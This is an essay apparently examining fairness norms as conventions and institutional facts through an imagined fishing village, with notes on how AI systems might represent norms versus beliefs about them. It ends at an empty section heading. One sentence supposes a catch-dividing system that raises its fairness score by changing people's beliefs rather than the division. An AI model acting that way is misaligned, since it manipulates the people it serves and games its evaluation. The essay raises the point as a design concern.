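# Fairness norms as conventions: when shared acceptance makes the norm, and where beliefs about it still go wrong

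## Norms, acceptance and a model's two concepts

A fairness norm is a norm about how people should divide benefits, burdens or turns among themselves. Colleagues have such norms for splitting a bonus, and families have them for deciding which child looks after an ageing parent. Few groups write these norms down, and they differ between groups. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about what it takes for a group to have a fairness norm, and in particular about how far the norm consists in people accepting it. The answer matters to people who build AI systems, because a system that deals with a group has to keep track of both the group's norms and what its members think those norms are.

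In an imagined fishing village, a few families own the boats, and the people on the beach have to divide the catch when a boat comes in. Everyone who went out might take an equal share, or the owner might take half for the boat and its upkeep and leave the rest to the crew. Either rule would let them divide the fish without a fight, provided everyone follows the same one. Real fishing communities face the same problem and do not always settle it neatly. Mangahas's *Fishing and Performing Fair Shares* describes the *mataw* fishers of Batanes in the Philippines, whose principles for sharing have changed over time and conflict with one another. Formal share partners are included when the dried fish is shared out, but so are close associates and people who turn up by chance.

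A norm, in the plain sense, is a group's rule about what its members may, must or must not do in a given situation. This is close to the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*. A norm differs from both a preference and a common habit. Wanting more fish is a preference, but a deckhand who complains "that's not how we share here" is appealing to a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) contrasts shared rules of fairness with the habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning. People brush their teeth regardless of what they expect others to do, but nobody asks for a salary in proportion to their education if they expect pay to follow seniority.

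A convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where another regularity could have worked instead. If the village calls its crews to the boats with a horn, a bell would work just as well, as long as everyone listens for the same signal. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, distinguishes conventions from social norms by the interests of the people who follow them. With a convention such as the horn or a form of greeting, everyone wants the same outcome, and a person who ignores it mostly hurts themselves. With a social norm, what a person would like to do conflicts with what the group wants, and breaking the norm leaves other people worse off.

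The sharing rule is a bit of both. An owner who takes half where the custom is equal shares takes fish from the others, which is worse than blowing the wrong horn. But the village also had at least two workable rules and needed to settle on one. Bicchieri describes a similar case in which two people need a common signalling code. Each prefers a different code, but both would rather share the one they like less than fail to communicate. If they then agree on a fine for using the wrong code, she thinks whether their convention has become a norm depends on whether each of them sticks to the code out of fear of the fine or out of a wish to communicate, which an observer could not tell from the signals alone.

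The village also has what the philosopher John Searle calls institutional facts, which hold only because a group accepts a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C". *The Construction of Social Reality* (Searle 1995) contrasts the snow near the top of Mount Everest, which would be there whatever anyone thought, with a five-dollar bill, which is money only because humans have an institution of money. The boat on the beach would be planks and an engine whatever the village thought, but it belongs to a particular family only because the village accepts that buying or inheriting a boat counts as making it yours. It is less obvious whether "the owner's share is half" is also an institutional fact.

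Whose acceptance counts depends on a person's reference group, the people whose conduct and opinions matter to them when they decide whether to follow a norm. For a deckhand, this is probably the other crews on the same beach, not the fish merchants in town. A deckhand who married in from along the coast, where owners take half, may have two reference groups with different norms. So it makes little sense to ask for *the* norm about catches without naming a group and a time.

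### What people think, what they think others think, and the rule

In everyday speech, "People here think the owner should get half" can mean three different things, and speakers rarely say which.

The sentence may be about private endorsement, which is what a person thinks people ought to do, whatever others think. Finding this out would require asking each villager alone and hoping for a frank answer. The sentence may instead be about believed endorsement, which is what a person thinks others privately endorse. A villager can be wrong about this. Or the sentence may be about the norm in force, which is the rule that governs the group's conduct and criticism at the time. To identify that rule, one would watch the landings to see who takes what and who gets scolded.

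The rule a village follows can differ from the one its members privately favour, for several reasons. Most villagers may favour equal shares but suppose that the others are content with half for the owner, so nobody objects when the owner takes half. Or everyone may favour equal shares and know that the others do too, but still follow the old rule because no crew wants to be the first to try the new one. In both villages, a survey of private opinion would find support for equal shares, but a visitor who acted on it at the next landing would be in trouble for breaking the rule still in force.

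People's private attitudes can differ widely from what others believe them to be. In a study by Robyn Dawes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms recounts, every landlord interviewed would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Strictly, the landlords misjudged other landlords' willingness to rent, not their opinion of what is right, though the two are close here.

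The norm in force can also differ from the most common behaviour. The same entry cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving when he studied them. They hunted alone so they would not have to share their prey, and took care to avoid being given gifts. They would not have taken this trouble unless they still felt bound by a norm of sharing, which a count of shared meals would miss.

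Private endorsement and believed endorsement are both facts about individual villagers. The first is what a villager personally endorses, and the second is what that villager thinks the others endorse. The norm in force is a fact about the village as a whole. Private endorsement is often the least useful of the three for predicting what somebody will do. Bicchieri reports that people's own normative beliefs often fail to correlate with their behaviour, while their beliefs about what the relevant group thinks correlate with it more reliably.

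### What it is for a model to have a concept

A model's concept here means an internal variable that a trained AI system uses to predict or reason about some feature of the world, whether or not the system understands that feature in any richer sense. John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* explains the idea with trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about the trees, but nothing in it would correspond to "tree" in any simple way, and someone who wanted to find the trees would have to work out which molecules made them up. In many trained neural networks, by contrast, something simple does respond to trees, such as a single neuron or a direction in the space of the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output).

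Researchers look for such directions with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. They run the network on many examples, some with the feature and some without, and fit a flat boundary that separates the two sets. They take the direction at right angles to the boundary as their candidate for the concept. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) treats the directions from several probes as geometric objects to see how a model's concepts relate to each other. A probe that works shows that the information is present, but to find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

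The height of a tall tree at the edge of a village and the villagers' guesses about that height are two variables. If a storm takes the top off in the night, the height changes but the guesses stay the same until morning. A rumour that a surveyor had measured the tree as enormous would change the guesses without changing the height. A system that had to predict both the length of the tree's shadow and the villagers' bets on the tree's height would do badly if it used one variable for both.

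*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives a small example of the same situation in a programming language called memo. A box has a candy label but holds a pencil. An observer knows this, but a friend has seen only the label. The program has one variable for what the box contains and another for what the friend believes it contains. The friend's guess depends on that belief, so the friend guesses candy. Nobody can write this program in a cut-down version of memo that lacks the command for "thinks". The nearest substitute gives the friend direct access to what the observer knows, so the model no longer includes the false belief.

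Language models appear to manage this separation. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". Capable models answer blue when asked what Anna believes and red when asked what colour the cup is. The researchers copied small parts of a model's internal state from one example into another and watched which answers changed. The part that stores the colour carries no mark of belief or reality, since changing it moved both kinds of answer about equally. A separate part, active at the point where the question comes, selects whether the model gives the colour Anna believes or the real one. So a model can have two concepts without a separate store for each, as long as it can tell the two questions apart.

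*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment on two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, in which probes could read off a character's belief and the facts separately. It also covers another study, by Bortoletto and colleagues, that compared models of different sizes, with and without instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions). In that study, the models' representation of the facts was rather stable, but their representation of a character's belief shifted with changes of wording that should have made no difference.

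### Why a rule is harder than a tree

All of these experiments use facts that don't depend on anyone's beliefs. The cup, for example, is red whatever Anna or anyone else thinks.

In a village that shares the catch equally, a newcomer who believes that the boat's owner takes half is wrong, and the villagers will correct them at the first landing. One person's false belief doesn't change the rule, just as it wouldn't change a tree's height. But if all the villagers woke up one morning believing that the owner takes half, and each expected the rest to believe it, the owners would take half and anyone who asked for an equal share would get a puzzled look. The villagers may be mistaken about what the rule was yesterday, but it is much harder to say that they are mistaken about what it is today.

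Bicchieri imagines the last person alive. A broken chair in the corner still exists after everyone else has gone, but norms do not, because they need people who collectively believe in them. Searle similarly argues that for features that exist only relative to observers, *seeming* to be so comes logically before *being* so. He also insists that such facts can be objective, since it isn't just his opinion that the paper in his pocket is a five-dollar bill. Together these claims create a difficulty, because a norm may be independent of what any one person believes about it and still depend on what they all believe.

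How much this matters depends on whether acceptance helps make the norm what it is or only keeps it going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* draws this distinction for institutions. The Supreme Court of the United States, for example, is made up of its judges and continues to exist because citizens accept its authority. If the villagers' acceptance only keeps the sharing rule going, it is a cause that can be described separately from the rule. But the dependence may be constitutive, meaning that the villagers' attitudes help make the fact what it is and do not merely cause or report it. In that case, a full concept of the norm includes a concept of some of those attitudes. Even then, the attitude need not be approval. A group collectively accepts a rule when it treats the rule as holding, gladly or grudgingly, so a deckhand can resent handing over half the catch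 and still treat the rule as holding.

On most days in most villages, the rule in force and people's beliefs about it agree, so a system that learns from data could predict the landings quite well with a single variable for both. It is also hard to check which of the two the system has learned. *NormGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can work out a group's norm by interacting with it, compares the agents' final beliefs with a known "ground-truth" norm. The agents often add rules that the norm does not contain, for example about queueing or about which zones to enter. A researcher in a real village has no known norm to compare against and would have to ask the villagers, whose beliefs about the rule need to be kept separate from the rule itself.

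Suppose the village buys a system to weigh and divide the catch, and its designer wants it to respect fairness. If the system follows private endorsement, it may give equal shares where everyone expects the owner to take half. If it follows believed endorsement, it may reinforce a rule that survives only because the villagers misread each other. Following the norm in force seems safer, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks half for the owner is unfair whatever the village accepts. And a system scored on whether people believe the division was fair could raise its score by changing their beliefs without changing the division.

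The designer's training data will not settle the matter, because the villagers' answers about fairness may fit the norm and the process that produced the answers equally well. Wentworth raises this problem for human values in general. The research literature also offers little help with the definitions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. In the village, the designer would learn from a record of preferences that the owners like one rule and the deckhands another.

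If a group's acceptance of a fairness rule helps make it the norm, how similar are the concept of the norm and the concept of what people believe about it? Do facts about fairness differ in this way from facts about one person's welfare? When the two concepts differ, especially because people misjudge what their neighbours think, which one does a trained system use, and which should its designer want it to use?

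## How collective acceptance makes a rule hold

There are two main explanations of how a group's acceptance can make a rule hold. According to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, the villagers follow a sharing rule because each of them expects the rest to follow it and would lose by acting alone. According to John Searle's work on institutions, the villagers give the owner a right to half of the catch by treating that half as the owner's.

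### Lewis's definition of convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the game-theoretic explanation its classic form in his book *Convention* (1969). He studied coordination problems, in which people all gain if they fit their actions together and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together and don't mind which of two restaurants they go to. Each should go wherever the other is going, but if they can't talk beforehand, knowing this doesn't help either of them choose.

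Lewis's definition is about a group whose members keep meeting the same kind of situation. A regularity in their behaviour is a convention if, every time:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all of them conform, as long as at least all but one do;
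5. everyone would prefer that all of them conform to some other, incompatible regularity, if at least all but one conformed to that.

He adds that these things must be common knowledge, which means everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. His final definition allows occasional exceptions.

The horn that calls the village's crews to the boats meets all five conditions. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that people can have a convention without knowing of any alternative. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge thought their language was still conventional, because they could have learned a different one that served them equally well with about the same effort. A village that has always shared its fish equally might likewise never have imagined another way.

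Lewis's conventions are a special case of what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. This makes a convention self-sustaining, because nobody has a reason to wait for a bell when everyone else is listening for the horn.

### Dividing a hundred fish

Suppose a boat owner and a deckhand have caught 100 fish. They simultaneously name the number they each want. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, both get what they asked for. If the demands add up to more, the two quarrel until the fish spoil and neither gets anything. Economists call this the Nash demand game, after the mathematician John Nash. The table gives the results for three possible demands, listing the owner's fish first.

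| | Deckhand asks for 40 | Deckhand asks for 50 | Deckhand asks for 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner asks for 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Owner asks for 50** | 50, 40 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Owner asks for 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the owner expects the deckhand to ask for 50, the owner should ask for 50 too. Asking for 51 would leave both with nothing, and asking for 49 would give up a fish for no reason. The same goes for the deckhand, so 50/50 is an equilibrium.

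But suppose the deckhand expects the owner to ask for 60. Now a demand for 41 gets him nothing and a demand for 39 gets him one fish fewer than he could have had, so he asks for 40. An owner who expects him to ask for 40 will ask for 60. So 60/40 is also an equilibrium, although the deckhand gets 20 fewer fish than the owner. The same reasoning works for all 99 ways to divide the 100 fish into whole numbers that give each of them at least one.

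The rules of the game don't favour any of the 99. What the two people do depends on what they expect of each other, even if they aren't certain. Suppose the deckhand thinks the owner will ask for either 50 or 60, and let *p* be the probability of 60. If the deckhand asks for 40, he gets 40 either way. If he asks for 50, he gets 50 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 40 when *p* is more than 1/5. So if he cares only about how many fish he takes home and sees a one-in-four chance that the owner will insist on 60, he does better to ask for 40. That demand keeps the division going, even though he may think it unfair.

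A sharing rule of this kind is not strictly a convention by Lewis's definition, which requires the parties to have roughly the same preferences. The owner and the deckhand both want to avoid a quarrel, but the owner would rather have 60/40 and the deckhand would rather have 50/50.

The economist Robert Sugden argued that Lewis's definition was too narrow in another way. In one of his examples, two people want the same thing, and each can fight for it or give way. Suppose the rule is that the person who already has it fights and the other gives way. If a fight would do them more harm than the thing is worth, each does best to follow the rule as long as the other does. But the person who gives way would much rather the other broke the rule and gave way too. Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf therefore dropped the requirement that everyone prefer that everyone conform. Their wider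 definition includes rules about property, where people's interests conflict.

### How expectations settle on a fairness rule

When many divisions would be self-enforcing, a group may settle on one because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York City on a given day if the two could not communicate. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. He called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. Young (2015) notes in *The Evolution of Social Norms* that an equal split is a prominent focal point in bargaining. Schelling also observed that the options right next to a focal point are among the least focal. For example, a division of 52 to 48 is almost equal, but neither person would expect the other to think of it.

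The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that people have no reason to choose an option just because it stands out, unless they can assume that others will choose it too. Sugden thinks people need shared ideas of what stands out even when they learn from experience. Suppose the owner and the deckhand have split every catch equally for years, and every catch has been small. Their past behaviour fits both the rule "split equally" and the rule "split small catches equally". When an enormous catch comes in, they will quarrel unless they extend the old pattern in the same way.

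Young relies more on history and chance. In his models, people see a sample of what others have done recently and usually make the best reply to it, but occasionally do something else by mistake or as an experiment. Groups tend to keep a norm for a long time, then switch quickly once enough people have departed from it. A norm lasts longer when such departures are less likely to change what people expect.

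The fish game shows how this could favour equality. Suppose the only possible rules are 50/50 and 60/40 in the owner's favour. The easiest way to upset the 50/50 rule is to make the deckhand think there is more than a one-in-five chance that the owner will ask for 60. The easiest way to upset the 60/40 rule is to make the owner think there is more than a one-in-six chance that the deckhand will ask for 50, because demanding 60 would then get the owner less than 50 on average. So a slightly smaller doubt is enough to upset the unequal rule, even if neither person cares about equality.

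Young describes an experiment by the economist Edoardo Gallo in which groups of six people, acting as buyers, repeatedly played the demand game against a computerised seller. They were dividing 17 tokens, a number Gallo chose because it doesn't divide evenly into halves or thirds. Before making a demand, each buyer saw a sample of what the seller had recently demanded from that buyer's neighbours in a network. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six buyers settled on the same demand for four rounds or more, but that demand ranged from 9 to 14 tokens across trials. The same game can therefore lead different groups to different rules. Because the seller was a program, the experiment is weaker evidence about how two groups of people would settle a division between them.

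Farm contracts in Illinois provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Young and Burke studied survey data on several thousand farms, including many where a landowner and a tenant divide each harvest. More than 98% of these share contracts used one of three divisions: half and half, two fifths and three fifths, or one third and two thirds. One would expect the shares to vary with soil quality, among other things. In one northern county, however, nearly every contract was half and half, although the best farms were almost twice as productive as the worst. Half and half was customary across the north of the state, while tenants in the south usually got three fifths or two thirds. Farms with the same soil in different regions often had different contracts.

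In Young's model of these contracts, a contract's appeal to the landowner is (1 − *x*)*s* + *γn*, where *x* is the tenant's share, *s* is the farm's expected output, *n* is the number of neighbouring farms that use the same contract, and *γ* measures how much conformity matters. On a farm with an expected output of 100, cutting the tenant's share from a half to two fifths would bring the landowner 10 more. But if all four neighbours split the output equally, the landowner will usually keep the equal split if 4*γ* is greater than 10.

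Young gives good evidence that custom, rather than something else such as local wages, holds the shares in place. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if wages produced exactly these simple fractions. He also reports that tenants on good land earn more without producing more than the soil would predict, so better farmers do not seem to be taking the better land. This doesn't show that farmers think half and half is fair, and Young deliberately uses "norm" for any self-enforcing pattern, whether or not people moralise about it.

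Another economist, Ken Binmore (2006), claims in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* that fairness norms evolved as a device for choosing among the infinitely many efficient equilibria of the repeated "game of life" that our prehuman ancestors played. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* sets out his reasoning in three steps. Social rules last only if they are equilibria. Among the rules that last, those with efficient results tend to spread, because groups compete and people pass on what works. Many rules meet both conditions, and people use fairness to choose among them.

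In Binmore's theory, people judge fairness by implicitly working out what they would agree to if they were going to swap identities at random after the bargain. This is close to the philosopher John Rawls's "original position". The owner and the deckhand would each consider which rule they would accept if they did not know which of them would own the boat tomorrow. Binmore therefore expects groups to settle on a division through reasoning their members share, whereas Young expects chance to play a large part. But Binmore still thinks a group can choose only among self-enforcing divisions.

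None of this fully explains the deckhand who complains "that's not how we share here". In the game, an owner who asks for 60 where everyone else asks for 50 has made a mistake that loses both sides their fish. The deckhand thinks the owner has also done something wrong. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one goes against other people's preferences as well as their own, and others will reproach them for it. Gilbert replied that this tendency still leaves out something essential, because rational people could follow one of Lewis's conventions without thinking that anyone ought to. She also thought he had tied conventions too closely to behaviour. Her example was a social circle that still has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, although hardly anyone sends them any more.

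### Status and the powers that come with it

Searle's explanation starts with the rights and duties. He imagines a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. Over the years the wall crumbles until only a line of stones is left. Anyone could step over the stones, but the tribe and its neighbours still treat them as the boundary. The status people have given the stones now keeps others out, as the wall's height once did.

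In Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C", the line of stones (X) counts as the boundary (Y) among these tribes (C). Similarly, half of a boat's catch (X) might count as the owner's share (Y) on the village beach (C). Larue (2022), in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, explains that such a status always brings what Searle calls deontic powers, such as rights, duties, permissions and prohibitions. The owner's half would otherwise be just a pile of fish, but its status means that the owner may sell it, the crew must leave it alone, and a deckhand who takes from it is stealing.

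Searle distinguishes rules that regulate something people could do anyway from rules that make a new activity possible. "Drive on the left" regulates driving, but there would be no chess without the rules of chess. "The owner takes half" resembles the driving rule in that people can divide fish without it, but nobody could have an owner's share unless the village had some rule about owners' shares.

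The philosophers Francesco Guala and Frank Hindriks think Searle overstates this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they see a "counts as" rule as little more than a way of naming behaviour that ordinary rules already regulate. On their view, "half of the catch counts as the owner's share" means "let the owner take half" and adds a convenient name. They take institutions to be rules that people have an incentive to follow when others do, so Searle's status and Lewis's equilibrium describe the same thing.

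According to Larue, Searle answers that an equilibrium is neither sufficient nor necessary for an institution. Two people who row a boat in time are in equilibrium, but they have not created an institution. Property rights in the United States exist because federal institutions create and enforce them, whether or not those rights solve a coordination problem. The first example is more convincing than the second, since an equilibrium theorist could say that officials enforce property law partly because they expect other officials to do the same.

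Money raises a further difficulty for Searle. Where people use squirrel pelts to buy things, the pelts are money, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that saying people also collectively accept them as money adds nothing. If a trader turns down a pelt, the buyer is disappointed, but the trader has not violated anyone's rights. Fairness rules are a better case for Searle. When an owner takes too much, the crew are likely to feel cheated, not just surprised.

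In *Making the Social World* (2010), Searle uses "acceptance" for everything from enthusiasm to a grudging recognition that one can do nothing about the institution one lives under. So a deckhand who resents handing over half the catch still accepts the rule in this sense.

### Accepting a rule together

Searle, Gilbert and the philosopher Raimo Tuomela all think accepting something together is more than each person accepting it separately. Larue illustrates the difference with two people walking side by side. They may happen to be going the same way, or they may be out for a walk together, and an onlooker might not be able to tell which.

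For Searle, the difference is in each walker's mind. Each has an intention of the form "we are walking", and he treats such we-intentions as basic, meaning that they cannot be analysed into what each person separately intends and believes. When the villagers accept a rule, each of them has a "we" attitude of this kind.

Gilbert thinks the two walkers have made a joint commitment and form what she calls a plural subject. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, and each owes it to the other to keep to it. If one of them turns off without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Similarly, a village that accepts a sharing rule has committed itself as a body to upholding it. Gilbert thought Lewis lacked an explanation of reproach. On her account, an owner who takes too much can be reproached because he has failed to do something he owed the crew.

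In *Collective acceptance, social institutions, and social reality*, Tuomela holds that people normally accept a rule in the "we-mode", that is, as members of the group and for the group. They are then collectively committed to the rule. Unlike Searle, he tries to analyse the shared attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that one can explain acting as a group member in individual terms, as each person pursuing a goal on the understanding that the others are too.

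The three views differ on what happens when someone changes his mind. Suppose one deckhand stops accepting the rule that the owner gets half. On Searle's view, the rule survives as long as enough of the others keep recognising it. Gilbert would add that the deckhand is still bound by it until the others release him. On Tuomela's view, he could reject the rule as a private person and still accept it as a member of the crew, so his change of mind might make no difference to what the village accepts.

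### Why a group cannot be wrong about its own conditions

If the village's acceptance makes half the catch the owner's, it is hard to see how the whole village could be mistaken about it. The philosopher Amie Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, turned this thought into an argument. She starts from Searle's account and states exactly how an institution depends on acceptance. Let *K* be an institutional kind, such as money or the owner's share. Her principle is that something is *K* if and only if there is a set of conditions such that

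- the group collectively accepts that anything meeting those conditions is *K*, and
- the thing in question meets them.

She means this as a logical claim, not a causal one. She says the idea of money presupposes that people agree about what counts as money, so the dependence she claims is constitutive.

It follows that the group cannot be wrong about the conditions it accepts as sufficient. In the village, the argument goes like this:

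1. The villagers collectively accept that any fish in the half set aside at the landing belongs to the owner's share.
2. Take any fish in that half.
3. There is a condition that the villagers accept as sufficient for belonging to the owner's share, namely being in that half, and this fish meets it.
4. By Thomasson's principle, the fish belongs to the owner's share.
5. The same is true of every other fish in that half, so every one of them belongs to the owner's share. That is what the villagers accepted in the first place, so what they accepted is true.

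The argument holds even if the villagers aren't clever or well informed, and even if half isn't a reasonable amount. It would also hold if they accepted a tenth. A visiting economist who told them that the owner's share was really a third would be wrong, because the share they accept is half.

The principle also means that the villagers cannot have owners' shares while knowing nothing about what makes something an owner's share. If anything is part of the owner's share, the villagers must accept some condition as sufficient for it, and the argument above shows that what they accept is true.

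Gold is different on both counts. People handled it for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was the element with atomic number 79, and it would have been that element even if nobody had ever found out. People could also all be wrong about what counts as gold. If everyone accepted that any shiny yellow mineral was gold, fool's gold would still be iron sulphide. The fourth step of the village argument therefore fails for gold, because no principle leads from "everyone accepts that this is enough to be gold" to "this is enough to be gold". People who accept something about gold are trying to describe a thing that already exists, whereas the villagers set the owner's share by accepting that it is half of the catch.

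Thomasson has a second principle for things like laws, companies and sharing rules, which are not physical objects with a new status. A law, for instance, exists if and only if the group accepts that there is one whenever certain conditions are met, such as a vote in the legislature, and those conditions are met. Similarly, a village might accept that whatever the owners and crews shake hands on in spring is the sharing rule for the season. This principle protects the group from error in the same way as the first. Most groups never put such principles into words, but Thomasson thinks a practice of accepting some things as *K* and rejecting others is enough.

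People can accept a rule without knowing that their acceptance is what makes it hold. Thomasson borrows Searle's example of subjects who believe that God made their ruler king, when he is king because they accept him. Similarly, someone may know that cowry shells are money without realising that they are money only because people accept them. So a villager can know that half goes to the owner but have a completely mistaken belief about why.

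The protection against shared error also covers only the present. If people stop accepting cowry shells and start using pieces of gold, the shells are no longer money. They were money once, though, and later generations may all get that wrong.

Not every social fact depends on acceptance in this way. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, points out that an economy can be in recession before anyone has the idea of a recession. Money requires people to have thoughts about money, but not about every note. A ten-dollar bill that falls from the printing press into a crack in the floor is still a ten-dollar bill. But for someone to be prime minister, people must have thoughts about the office and regard that person as holding it. A sharing rule seems most like money. The villagers need the idea of an owner's share, but a fish that slid unseen under a net before the crew divided the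 catch may belong partly to the owner even though nobody has thought about that fish.

On Thomasson's account, a group is protected from error only about the conditions it accepts as sufficient, and people outside the group don't share that protection. Guala denies that people have any such protection.

### What counts as acceptance

On both explanations, one villager's mistake leaves the rule as it was, but a change in the whole village's attitudes can change it.

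Game theorists and Searle mean different things by acceptance. For game theorists, people accept a rule when they follow it because they expect others to. This belief about what others will do is called an empirical expectation. For Searle, people accept a rule when they recognise the rights and duties it gives them, whatever they think of it.

Suppose the boat owners in a village always slip a few extra fish into their own baskets. Everyone expects it, and no deckhand thinks it is worth a fight. This is an equilibrium, so it may be a norm by Young's broad definition. But if nobody thinks the owners are entitled to the extra fish, and the owners hide them when people are looking, the village has not given those fish the status of an owner's share. In another village, everyone might agree that a tenth of each catch belongs to the widows of drowned fishermen, although most crews quietly keep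 it. Searle could say that the widows have a right to the fish, but Lewis could not call the tenth a convention, since hardly anyone hands it over.

The two explanations also give different reasons why people's beliefs about a norm so often match it. In the fish game, expectations come true because people act on them. The owner and the deckhand each expect the other to ask for 50, so they both ask for 50. This causal process can go wrong, for example if a deckhand has misheard what the other crews are asking for. In Thomasson's argument, no such process is needed, because what the villagers accept as an owner's share is an owner's share by definition. The norm's dependence on acceptance is constitutive if she is right, but perhaps only causal if the game theorists are.

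## Who can be wrong about a norm, and who about a person's welfare

The villagers can all be wrong about nearly everything to do with sharing fish, except the conditions that Thomasson's argument protects from error. They can also be wrong about how well a neighbour is doing, whatever anyone accepts, even though a person's welfare, like the norm, may depend on what goes on in somebody's mind.

### Mistakes that a whole village can make

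Suppose a village divides each catch equally. One evening two herring stick to the bottom of a crate, and one deckhand goes home with two fish fewer than the rest. Nobody ever notices, so everyone wrongly believes that the crew divided the catch equally. The villagers' acceptance determines what counts as an equal division, but whether this one was equal depends on how many fish each person took home.

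Khalidi makes a similar point about war. Two countries might drift from a border skirmish into fighting prolonged enough to be a war, even if neither declared one and nobody thought of it as one. Searle disagrees because he thinks something is a war only if people think it is. He says that if a cocktail party for everyone in Paris got out of hand and had a higher casualty rate than the Battle of Austerlitz, it would still be a cocktail party. Khalidi replies that a judge or a sociologist could correctly call it a brawl, even if all the guests insisted otherwise. The herring example supports Khalidi, since nobody would tell the deckhand that he got an equal share because everyone thought he did.

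Some rules do make one person's ruling final. In Khalidi's example, officials may wrongly believe that an applicant for permanent residence has a criminal record, but their decision usually still determines whether she is a permanent resident. *A Realer Institutional Reality* (Flynn 2012) describes an umpire who is supposed to call a strike only when the pitch was one, but whose call makes it function as a strike in the game. If the village had agreed that a deckhand's share is whatever the harbour master hands out, the deckhand with two fewer fish would have received his share, and could complain only that the harbour master had counted badly.

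A village can also be wrong about what its rule requires. Thomasson's argument rules out error about sufficient conditions, but not about necessary ones. Suppose every villager would say that nobody gets a share without going to sea. The villagers also accept that anyone who signed on with a boat in spring gets a share of whatever it catches. In June a deckhand who signed on breaks his arm, stays ashore and collects his fish as usual. He meets a condition that the village accepts as sufficient, so by Thomasson's principle he has a right to a share. Since he has not been to sea, going to sea cannot be necessary, and everyone in the village was wrong to believe it was.

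The villagers might also believe that their patron saint ordained equal shares, much as Searle's subjects believe that God made their king. Flynn points out that an institution may rest on such beliefs. The ancient Egyptians recognised the Pharaoh's powers because they took him to be a descendant of the sun god Re, and Catholics recognise the pope's because they believe that God made Simon Peter the leader of the apostles. Such a belief is about something that people's acceptance did not create, so it can be false even though the powers are real. If a historian showed the villagers that a priest had invented the saint's decree in 1850, equal shares would still be the rule at first. The rule might not last, though, because people who had accepted it for the saint's sake would no longer have that reason to accept it.

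People can also be mistaken about what a rule does. Thomasson mentions Marxist and feminist claims that practices involving money and the division of labour oppress people in ways that nobody intended or noticed. For example, if equal shares leave boat owners too little for repairs, the village may not find out until a boat sinks.

A single villager is less protected from error about the rule than the village as a whole. Hindriks (2006) explains in *Acceptance-dependence* that somebody may believe that shells are money partly because he assumes that others treat them as money. If they don't, he is wrong. A deckhand who assumes that the other crews accept half for the owner can be wrong in the same way. Outsiders can all be wrong at once, as when everyone in the next village mistakenly believes that the owners here take a third. Their beliefs did nothing to create the rule, so Thomasson thinks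 they have to discover it as they would a fact about gold.

Since a rule depends on what people accept now, a belief about it that was true in spring may be false by autumn. A deckhand who spends six months on a cargo ship may come home to a rule he has never heard of. Hindriks allows that a group may accept an authority whose declarations settle what counts, and in that case most of the group can be wrong about the rule. If villagers accept that a council of skippers sets the shares, and the council changes them overnight, villagers who haven't heard of the change have a false belief about the rule.

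### Unfairness that nobody has noticed

A group can also treat people unequally without anyone suspecting it. Suppose everyone in a crew gets the same number of fish, but the men who divide the catch look down on families who moved to the coast from inland. Without thinking about it, they give those families the smaller fish, and nobody has ever weighed the baskets. This pattern depends on people's attitudes toward inland families, not on their attitudes toward the pattern itself.

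Thomasson thinks Searle overlooked facts of this kind. For example, a group can be bigoted without anyone believing that it is. Khalidi adds that racists may deny being racist and that their victims may have no concept of racism. Searle answered that racists assign a status to certain people, and that no such status can exist unless people represent it. But Khalidi points out that the racists have to represent race, not racism. Likewise, the men who divide the fish need the idea of an inland family but not the idea of discrimination.

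Facts about what most people think are similar. It might be true that 70% of Americans support the death penalty even if nobody had asked them. Hindriks says that something is popular in a group if many people in the group like it. They don't also have to judge that they like it. An authority can make a banknote money by declaring it money, but it can't make something popular that way. Likewise, if most of the villagers privately prefer equal shares, every villager could be wrong about that.

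So people can all be wrong about a fact that depends on their minds. Thomasson's argument applies only when the fact depends on people accepting something about that kind of fact. Someone could learn what the villagers accept about their sharing rule by asking them, but would have to weigh the fish to find out about the inland families.

### Guala's objection

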